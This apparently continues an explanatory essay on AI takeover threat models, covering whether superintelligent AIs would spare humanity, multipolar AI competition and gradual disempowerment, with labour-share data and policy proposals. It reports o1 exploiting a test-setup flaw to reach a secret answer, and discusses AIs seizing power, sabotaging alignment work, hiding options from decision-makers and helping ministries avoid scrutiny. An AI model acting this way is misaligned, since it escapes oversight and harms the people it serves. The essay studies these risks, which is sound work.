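Competition would eliminate kindness more quickly if caring AIs spent a larger share of their resources on humans. In the Price equation example they spent a tenth, but the real share might be far smaller.

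Yudkowsky argues in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that an AI with no wish to spare the Earth won't do so just because the sacrifice would be small. He is responding to people who expect superintelligences to leave the Earth alone because the solar system is so large. He imagines an AI that surrounds the Sun with solar collectors to capture all its energy. The Earth receives about 0.000000045 percent of the Sun's light, so the AI would give up that share of the energy if it left a gap for the Earth. The same share of the luxury-goods magnate Bernard Arnault's $170 billion would be $77, and Arnault doesn't give a stranger $77 just because he can easily afford to.

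Trade might not protect humans either, for the same reason that comparative advantage didn't protect horses once machines could do their work. Yudkowsky compares relying on trade to trying to sell the billionaire Bernard Arnault a biscuit for $77 when he can buy one elsewhere for less.

He also explains why an AI would want so much energy. Developers would regard an AI that went to live in the woods with one solar panel as a failure, and would build a more ambitious one. In a 2024 security test, OpenAI's o1 model was supposed to break into a server, but a fault in the test had kept the server from starting. The model scanned the network, found another mistake in the setup, and used it to start a new copy of the server that printed the secret answer. Yudkowsky thinks that training AIs on harder and harder problems will generally make them this persistent.

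Having many AIs makes matters worse in this respect. If nine of them were content with a small solar farm and the tenth wanted all the sunlight, people would be safe only if the nine were willing and able to stop the tenth.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI, agrees that an AI with no concern at all for people might kill them. But he thinks it is just as important that an AI that cared even very slightly would keep them alive, because doing so would use so few of its resources. He made this argument in 2023 in replies to Yudkowsky's colleague Nate Soares, guessing that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion.

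A trillionth of the world's yearly output is about $100, and the share in Yudkowsky's example would be roughly $50,000. Humanity spends far more than that on protecting rare animals. Christiano thinks people would give more than a millionth of their resources, or about $100 million a year, to helping whatever weaker creatures existed. By that estimate, an AI could be about 2,000 times less generous than humanity and still leave the gap.

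Keeping humans alive could take even less sunlight. According to Yudkowsky, a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. That is about five millionths of the sunlight reaching the Earth, and Arnault's equivalent payment would be less than a tenth of a cent. Growing food wastes most of the light that falls on a field, but an AI could make food more efficiently to save energy.

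The main disagreement is over how likely an AI is to have this slight concern. Yudkowsky thinks human kindness came from many accidents of evolution that AIs won't share. Christiano replies that if many different accidents can each produce kindness, it is probably not so rare. Humans are also the only highly intelligent species anyone has observed, and they are a little kind to the weak. AIs learn from human writing, and their training rewards them for treating people well.

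Soares doubts that slight kindness would be enough. An AI might want to help weaker beings but have its own idea of what helping means. He suggests that if people met a young alien species, they would probably want to teach it about friendship instead of just granting its wishes. An AI might likewise change humans until they suited it better, as people bred wolves into dogs. Or it might grant every human wish, and only the most careful people would survive the results.

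Small preferences could also work against people. An AI that cared slightly about something else, such as turning the Earth into a data centre, might prefer that to keeping people alive. Christiano allows for this and puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent. He thinks confident predictions that everyone would die are mistaken, but he still considers a takeover disastrous.

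Soares also asked why an AI would spare clever opponents who might build a rival superintelligence. Another participant answered that the AI could assign several superintelligent guards to every person, because running the guards would take few resources compared with feeding the people. Humans guarded this way would survive, but with less freedom than most pet dogs have.

### When kindness is expensive

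Christiano accepts that kindness will disappear from AIs if it is a serious handicap in training for long enough. Evolution more or less stopped shaping people's instincts once they became clever, but developers will go on training AIs as the AIs become more intelligent. So he and Hendrycks differ mainly about how serious the handicap would be.

If caring AIs spend a tenth of their resources on humans, their numbers relative to the others halve in about seven generations. If they give up only the energy lost through the gap in the solar collectors, halving takes about 1.5 billion generations. Even at one generation a month, that is more than 100 million years, and many other things would affect the AIs' values long before this disadvantage did.

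Keeping humans alive would take a small share of the AIs' resources only once they can use the whole solar system. Until then, they are confined to the Earth, where farms and pastures take up about a third of the land. The AIs would also have to build their industry without ruining the climate or poisoning the air. Christiano guesses that this would delay them by about a month, which is almost nothing to an AI that has no rivals and expects to last for billions of years.

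If AIs were racing each other and their economies doubled every month, as Hanson expects for ems, an AI that waited a month to protect people would have an economy half the size of one that didn't. It might then lose a war, and the winner would decide what happened to humans. Christiano considers this kind of conflict the most likely reason for humanity to die after an AI takeover. An AI might be fond of people and still ruin their air to avoid losing.

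A balance of power therefore helps people only if it makes the AIs feel secure. If none of them can gain much by moving a month earlier, each can be kind without much risk. If every AI fears an attack, a delay is as hard to accept as keeping an idle horse was for a farmer with mechanised neighbours. The AIs could all agree to wait so that none loses ground. They have ways to reach such agreements, but would include this term only if at least one of them asked for it.

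### Ten AIs instead of one

With ten masters instead of one, it is more likely that at least one would harm people, as the earlier example showed, but also that at least one would want to keep them. Suppose that each has a 20 percent chance of caring about people and, as before, a 95 percent chance of refraining from harm, independently of the rest. The chances change like this:

| Number of AIs | At least one cares | All refrain from harm |
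|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 95% |
| 3 | 49% | 86% |
| 10 | 89% | 60% |
| 50 | over 99.99% | 8% |

If each of ten AIs independently has a 20 percent chance of being friendly to humans and a 5 percent chance of being hostile, the chance that at least one is friendly is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89 percent, and the chance that none is hostile is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. Which figure matters more depends on whether attack or defense is easier. If one friendly AI can protect people from all the others, for example with sealed cities and good air filters, the 89 percent matters more. If one hostile AI can kill everybody before the others react, the 60 percent matters more, and people would be safer with a single AI.

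A friendly AI wouldn't need many resources to keep sunlight reaching the Earth. If it owned only a millionth of the Sun's output, the Earth's sunlight would take up less than 0.05% of its share. But the other AIs would have to respect its claim to that share, and they might not if the friendly AI were too weak to defend itself.

The 95 percent figure is optimistic if Yudkowsky is right that an indifferent AI would eventually take the sunlight. If each AI had a 20 percent chance of caring about people, and only those that cared refrained from harming them, the chance that all ten would refrain would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. People would then have to rely entirely on defence.

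The AIs' values would probably not be independent either. Hendrycks expects a lot of variety because armies, firms and private users will want AIs for different purposes, but AIs with different jobs can still have much the same values if developers train them alike. An error in a shared training method could then make them all indifferent to people. Firms also copy successful rivals, as Microsoft did with its browser.

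If the ten AIs were exactly alike, the chances would be the same as for a single AI: 20 percent that at least one cares about humans and 95 percent that all refrain from harm. If they are equally likely to be all alike or independent, those chances are about 55 and 77 percent. Similarity therefore makes both a rogue AI and a protector less likely. Developers could try to improve the odds of a protector by deliberately training some AIs in different ways, though each new method might also produce a dangerous AI.

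People would be better off with two AI protectors than with one, because they could leave one for the other. If each of ten independent AIs has a 20 percent chance of caring about humans, the chance that at least two do is about 62 percent. The chance that exactly one does is about 27 percent, and people who fell out with that AI would have no other protector.

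## Gradual disempowerment compared with the pet outcome

People could lose most of their influence before any AI was strong enough to protect or threaten them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) call this gradual disempowerment in *Position*, a paper they presented at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. In their account, firms, governments and private individuals hand one task after another to AI because it does the work better or more cheaply, until civilisation no longer responds to people. This could happen, they argue, even if no AI disobeyed anyone or wanted power.

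The argument begins with why large institutions serve people. One reason is deliberate control, as when people vote or stop buying from a firm. Another is that institutions can't run without people. Even a dictator has some reason to keep the population fed and educated, because hungry, illiterate people pay little tax and make poor soldiers. AI that could do people's jobs would remove this dependence. It would also weaken deliberate control, since people can't threaten to strike at an organisation that doesn't employ them.

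### What institutions need from people

CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* illustrates the economic part with an imaginary hammer manufacturer whose owner has known the workers' families for years. A competitor buys robots to make hammers faster and AI agents to run the office. Customers want the cheapest hammer and don't care who made it, so the owner must lay off the staff or go out of business.

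Besides their pay, the workers lose the power to strike or to refuse to make something dangerous. Without wages, they also lose their influence over what other firms produce, because firms make what people with money want to buy. If every industry replaced its workers, firms would produce what the owners of the machines wanted and, increasingly, what the machines themselves needed.

Culture has depended on people as its authors and audience, and on their staying alive. The Shakers, a Christian sect, had several thousand members in the United States in the nineteenth century. They have almost died out because they were celibate and could grow only by taking in outsiders. Ideas that harm the people who hold them tend to stay rare for similar reasons. If AIs wrote most of what people read and watched, and kept many of them company, a harmful idea could spread without healthy followers to pass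 it on.

States need people to pay taxes, enforce laws and fight. Jan Kulveit told CBS News that states that don't need their citizens are less likely to be democratic. He compared them to today's oil states, many of them authoritarian, whose rulers don't depend on taxing most of the population. AI could reduce a government's dependence on its citizens much more than oil does, since even an oil-rich ruler needs soldiers who will obey.

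Norway found oil in 1969 and has stayed democratic, which suggests that good institutions can survive large oil revenues. But Norway was already a stable democracy, and its government still needs Norwegians as nurses, teachers and soldiers. We don't know what happens when a state needs almost nobody, because no country has yet been in that position.

### How losses in one place spread

People who study one of these systems often expect another to make up for its failures. An economist may say that the state can tax the machines and share out the money, and a political scientist may say that an angry public would force the state to do it. Kulveit compares such answers to a shell game because each relies on some other system, while AI weakens people's position in all of them at once.

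For example, a firm that no longer needs workers could use some of its profits to lobby against a tax on machines and to fund AI-generated news and entertainment that made the tax unpopular. If the tax failed, people would have less money to support newspapers and candidates of their own, and the next tax would be harder to pass.

A simple calculation shows how much these connections could matter. Suppose that people start with full influence over the economy, culture and the state, and that AI removes 2 percent of what remains in each every year. If the three are connected, each also loses an amount equal to 5 percent of the average loss so far in the other two. With x as the influence people have left,

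next year's x = x − 0.02x − 0.05(1 − x).

| Year | Influence left if the systems are separate | Influence left if they are connected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 82% | 77% |
| 20 | 67% | 46% |
| 30 | 55% | 5% |

The rates are invented, and nobody can measure influence as a single percentage. But after ten years the two cases look much alike, so people who waited for clear evidence of a spiral would miss the years when the spiral was easiest to stop.

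The connections could help people too. If a strong constitution kept the state fully responsive throughout, people would still have about 35 percent of their influence over the economy and culture in year 30, instead of 5 percent.

Others had described parts of this before. In "What failure looks like" (2019), Paul Christiano suggested that AI would be much better at pursuing goals people can measure than goals they can't. It might reduce the number of reported crimes without making anyone safer, and society would slowly become impossible to steer. In his 2021 account of multipolar failure, Andrew Critch imagined a "production web" of automated companies that trade with one another too fast for people to follow. The companies eventually use up things people need to live, such as farmland and drinking water, although nobody told them to.

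### How the two ideas differ

Gradual disempowerment is a process, whereas the pet outcome is a condition that people might end up in.

| | Gradual disempowerment | Pet outcome |
|---|---|---|
| What it is | People lose influence step by step | People live at the discretion of AIs |
| When it can happen | It can start well before superintelligence | Once AIs are too capable for people to overrule |
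| Must AIs have goals of their own? | No | Yes, at least a wish to keep people |
| Would aligning each AI prevent it? | Disputed | Only if people could still overrule the AIs |
| How people fare materially | Perhaps better at first, then possibly much worse | Well, for as long as the AIs are willing |
| Can people reverse it? | Early on, but perhaps not later | Only with the AIs' consent |

A hospital that replaces its doctors with software is already contributing to gradual disempowerment. The software only has to be cheap and good enough, and can be worse than the hospital's best surgeon. People become pets much later, when they can neither overrule the AIs nor manage without them.

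Gradual disempowerment could happen even if AIs had no preferences of their own. The pet outcome requires AIs that prefer to keep people alive, because they would get nothing in return for doing so. Someone who doubts that AIs will ever have preferences can therefore still worry about gradual disempowerment, but can't consistently expect humans to become pets.

Alignment is the most disputed of these differences. An AI that faithfully helps one person can still leave others worse off. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) simulated an AI assistant helping one user in a small grid of squares that a bystander also occupied. Depending on the setup, the bystander lost power in 27 to 96 percent of the randomly generated grids. Both extremes occurred when the assistant could intervene directly. The rate was 96 percent if it tried to work out and pursue the user's goal, and 27 percent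 if it tried to increase the user's options. These rates are weak evidence about a real economy, because a grid has no laws or markets through which a bystander could object.

Whether humans end up as pets depends partly on how the AIs are aligned. As Sparrow points out, a benevolent AI would still be our keeper. An AI that reliably accepted correction would leave people in charge for as long as they could correct it.

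People could reverse the early stages of gradual disempowerment by hiring staff again or changing the law, but this gets harder as they forget how to do the work. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that people who stop practising a skill come to rely on the system that replaced them, and may then find that nobody can fix it when it fails. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of control could eventually become irreversible in practice, even if no AI tried to stop people from regaining it.

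### Either can happen without the other

Obedient AIs with no wishes of their own could run a country's ministries and factories while a formula written decades ago sets everyone's benefits. Most citizens don't understand the formula, and those who do can't get parliament to act. If food prices rise faster than benefits, people go hungry, although no AI has decided to starve them. These people have lost their influence, but they aren't pets, because nobody is keeping them.

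People could also become pets without any gradual decline. Several superintelligences might seize power within a week, while most adults still had jobs and elections still changed governments, and then agree to look after everyone.

Gradual disempowerment could also lead to the pet outcome. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an essay mostly critical of the idea, gives the most detailed scenario for it. In it, about twenty companies develop leading AIs in rival blocs that include the United States, China and the European Union, and hundreds of smaller firms adapt these AIs for particular customers. The AIs don't seek power, but they spend some resources on pointless projects of their own when they can get away with it. Using them is still profitable, so firms that tolerate this get ahead of firms that don't.

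People like to believe they are doing the right thing, so many of them come to think the AIs' projects are worthwhile. They campaign for AI rights and choose AIs that play down the risks. A cautious minority put their money in shares, but they have to use the same AIs to keep up, and the group shrinks.

Suppose the AIs in this world then acquire property and become superintelligent. None can overpower the rest, because twenty companies have been developing them in parallel. Elections continue, but AIs that no parliament could replace run the armies and power stations. A few AIs began as companions and still enjoy human company, so they pay for people's food, homes and medicine, and the other AIs don't interfere. People are now pets in a stable multipolar world, although no AI seized power.

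*The Silent Consensus* compares this kind of future to riding in a very nice car with no control over where it is going. In that future, any work people still do is mostly a game to keep them entertained. The lecturer considers the objection that humans don't control the world today either, since no single "we" decides what happens. He agrees, but replies that no other species seriously competes with humans for resources. Humans could lose that position even though they have never acted as a single group.

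### Why the paper's authors expect worse

Gradual disempowerment would end with humans as comfortable pets only if some AIs wanted to keep them, and nothing earlier in the process makes that likely. A pet has an owner who looks after it, whereas disempowered people could depend on institutions that gain nothing from feeding them.

Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might get richer for a while as they lost influence. But they regard a permanent loss of influence as an existential catastrophe in itself, and they fear that people could eventually struggle to get even basic necessities. Competition for land and energy would make this more likely.

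David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's authors, described to 80,000 Hours an uneasy middle stage in which people might live on a universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone. If they had no other income, they could get richer only by persuading the government to give their group more. Many would become something like full-time activists because they felt they had to.

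Duvenaud also expects moral objections to the payments. The resources that support one "legacy human" might be enough to run millions of virtual beings that seemed more sympathetic and morally better, so keeping the human could look irresponsible. A kind AI might find this argument persuasive, so general benevolence would not be enough to protect people. The AIs would have to care about humans in particular, much as some riders want a real horse even when a machine would be cheaper.

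The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz is even more pessimistic. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he writes that humans probably wouldn't survive the process for long, and that he knows of no good solution. Other readers of the paper are less worried, because a small share of a much larger economy could support everyone if people managed to keep that share.

### Would aligned AIs warn people in time?

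Most critics accept that AI could take power away from ordinary citizens, but doubt that it could take power away from everybody if developers had solved alignment. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a few dozen people might control the leading companies and governments. They could ask truthful AIs where events were heading and learn that they were about to lose control. So few people should be able to agree on a way to stop it. The critic guesses that a world in which all humans lose power despite successful alignment is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

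The critic also expects humans to keep owning the machines, as Trammell and Patel assume, and thinks governments could tax AIs at more than 50 percent if they earned large wages. In reply to a similar objection, one of the paper's authors said that AIs might well acquire rights, and expected the critics' assumption that they won't to fail first. If AIs could own property, they could accumulate wealth, which would affect the human share as Millidge describes.

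Another critic asked what would stop a politician from winning an election by pointing out that people were starving while the country built gold statues of AI gods. It would take very thorough manipulation to make voters miss that. But voters would more likely face many small decisions about land and electricity, each with a sensible justification.

Defenders of the paper reply that the critics' idea of solved alignment assumes too much. Companies, ministries and armies deploy most AIs, and an AI could be perfectly aligned with a ministry's aims without serving the public. It might, for instance, help the ministry avoid scrutiny. Alignment would prevent gradual disempowerment if "aligned" meant that an AI carries out what humanity as a whole would want after careful thought, but developers are aiming for much less.

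Several critics suggest giving everyone an AI that represents their interests. It could read every bill before parliament and negotiate with other people's AIs, so citizens could defend themselves even if they were busy or badly informed. Duvenaud doubts that governments would let citizens have AIs capable of organising a coup, or even an effective protest. If the state kept the best models for itself, each citizen's AI would be loyal but less capable than the state's.

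People might also ignore good advice. Someone may want to be healthy in ten years but not want to be nagged today, and an AI that respects the second wish is still doing what its user asked. Whole societies have such conflicts, so obedient AIs could help people do things they later regret.

Christiano argues that the damage from this would be limited. If only 1 percent of people followed good advice, humanity might lose 99 percent of its influence, but only once. The remaining 1 percent could keep their share by using the same strategies as any misaligned AI, and they might also help the others to choose better. That is enough to avoid total disempowerment, but the other 99 percent of people would remain without influence if the 1 percent didn't help them.

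Even people who listen may not be able to afford caution. An honest AI might tell its owner that it could build a more competitive successor, with a 90 percent chance that the successor would be aligned. An owner who was losing to rivals might accept the risk. After seven such upgrades, the chance that every successor had been aligned would be

0.9⁷ ≈ 48 percent.

The critic also objects that imperfect alignment might not last. Gradual disempowerment is most distinctive if AIs stay slightly misaligned for many years, but during those years millions of very fast AIs would be working on alignment. If they worked honestly, they would probably solve it. If they sabotaged the work, they would be seeking power, and the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. The objection is persuasive if alignment is mainly a technical problem, and less so if companies know how to build more truthful AIs but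 customers prefer flattering ones.

Because the process is gradual, the critic suggests leaving most of the work until the problem is clearer and better AIs can help. Waiting would be sensible if people kept the power to act on what they learned, but in the calculation above they have lost more than half their influence by year 20.

The critics make the stronger case that some humans would keep power, since an aligned AI could do a great deal for a president or the founder of an AI company. But most people would have hardly more control if they depended on a few dozen owners and their machines than if they depended on the machines alone.

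### What the statistics can show

If AI is making institutions less dependent on people, workers' share of national income should fall. In the United States, pay and benefits fell from a peak of about 58 percent of gross domestic income (all the income the economy generates) in 1970 to 49.6 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Who Is—and Who Isn’t—Getting the Biggest Piece of the Booming Economy*. 2026 is likely to be the first year since 1929 in which workers receive less than half.

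A separate official series tracks the labour share in businesses outside farming. The share was 66.2 percent in late 1960 and has mostly been between 54 and 57 percent since 2010, as Phillips (2026) shows in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*. The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives 53.0 percent for the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026) had put the previous quarter slightly lower, so the bureau has presumably revised that figure upwards since, though differences of a few tenths of a point mean little.

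The decline began decades ago, so AI can't explain most of it. Economists also blame foreign competition, weaker unions, lower taxes on capital and the growth of very profitable companies with few employees. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about six times as much profit as Walmart last year with less than a tenth of the staff. The economist Loukas Karabarbounis thinks AI may already be contributing, because it can do some of the work of highly paid people.

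If the labour share kept falling at its average pace since 1970, about 0.15 percentage points a year, it would take more than three centuries to reach zero. The gradual disempowerment thesis therefore depends on a much sharper fall than any recorded so far.

The rest of the income doesn't go to machines either. Townhall's *A New Study Pokes a Major Hole in the Left’s ‘Late-Stage Capitalism’* (2026) reports how the Tax Foundation, a research group, broke down each dollar of income. About 50 cents went to labour, 17 cents to capital, and another 17 cents to covering the wear and ageing of equipment. Most of the remainder went to taxes and the self-employed. Some of what counts as profit is really pay, such as the income of many partners in law firms and hedge funds.

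The labour share measures how human workers and human owners divide income. It could fall to zero even if people owned every robot and governed themselves well. It is still worth watching because it shows how much employers need people.

Consumer spending is another rough indicator, since it shows how much of the economy produces things for households. Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026) puts it at 67.6 percent of American output in the third quarter. In 1944 it was less than half, because the government was rationing goods and spending heavily on the war, so a low figure needn't mean machines are in charge. A high figure could also be misleading, because statisticians would still count a family's purchases as consumer spending if AI agents chose all of them.

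Other researchers have looked for loss of influence in individual lives. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines "situational disempowerment", in which a conversation with an AI leaves someone with a distorted view of reality, a value judgement that isn't really their own or a plan that goes against their values. According to *AI Is A Medium And It Will Change Us*, Anthropic researchers studied 1.5 million conversations and found people asking the AI to write intimate apologies and settle moral dilemmas for them. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases.

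*Who's in Charge?* makes clear that relying on an AI isn't necessarily disempowering. Someone who follows good advice about a tax form has lost nothing important. The danger for society is that teams of people and AIs could outcompete people working alone while the AIs distort what those teams value. Important work would then drift away from what people want, even with a person nominally in charge of every team.

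Benjamin Boudreaux and Alvin Moon of the research organisation RAND have modelled how this might happen to decision-making groups. In *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?*, published in Homeland Security Newswire, Boudreaux describes three ways for people to lose control. A group can automate its human members out of a decision, or it can let AIs become members. The AI can also choose which options people see, and Boudreaux considers this the hardest of the three to notice. For example, a minister might pick freely among three plans without knowing that the AI had discarded a fourth.

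Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override an AI's recommendations, how long they have to decide and how many kinds of decision the AI handles. The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If doctors used to reject one recommendation in ten and now reject one in a hundred, either the AI has improved or the doctors have stopped checking. A hospital could find out by inserting a few wrong recommendations in a safe test and counting how many the doctors catch. That test wouldn't show whether the AI leaves out options, but the hospital could check this by, for example, asking an independent team to list the options itself.

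### What people could do about it

Kulveit and colleagues want governments and researchers to start by measuring AI's influence directly. National accounts could report AI's share of the economy separately from labour and capital. Researchers could track how much popular culture AIs produce and how much they take part in writing and applying laws.

*Gradual Disempowerment* also proposes limits on AI's role. Governments could require human oversight of critical decisions, restrict what AIs may own, and tax the income AI produces, using some of the money to keep people involved in important work. Limits on ownership would rule out the protection Assadi hopes to get from AIs owning property. Any country that adopted strict limits on its own would risk falling behind, as Buterin's argument about competition implies.

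*Gradual Disempowerment* therefore also proposes making people more effective, through faster and more representative forms of democracy, AI outputs that people can understand, and AI delegates that argue for their users. Its most ambitious and least developed proposal is longer-term research on how to align a whole civilisation, including its markets and governments, rather than one AI at a time.

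Mitchell told CBS News that companies should add steps to automated work where a person has to stop and think. These would preserve skills and make mistakes easier to catch. Competition would make this hard for a single firm, so the law would probably have to require it.

Some governments have begun to talk about human control in general terms. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out the four protections he wants other countries to agree on:

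- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good, and bad actors can't get hold of it.

Burnham hopes to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He was responding to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the government. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute believes, though with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee it. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety methods would be enough for much more capable systems.

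These protections would help against an AI that escaped its makers' control, but they would do less about gradual disempowerment, because the hammer factory could comply with all four. Its robots do what the owner wants, inspectors can examine them and nobody uses them for harm, yet the workers still lose their jobs and bargaining power. Burnham also said that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future. That comes closer to the problem, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that governments would keep serving a public they no longer needed. To address this, a compact would have to cover what AIs may own and which public offices must stay in human hands.

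It would also need the United States, where several of the leading AI companies are based. President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). If the United States stayed out, every country that signed would have to decide how much growth and military strength it was willing to give up to keep people in charge.
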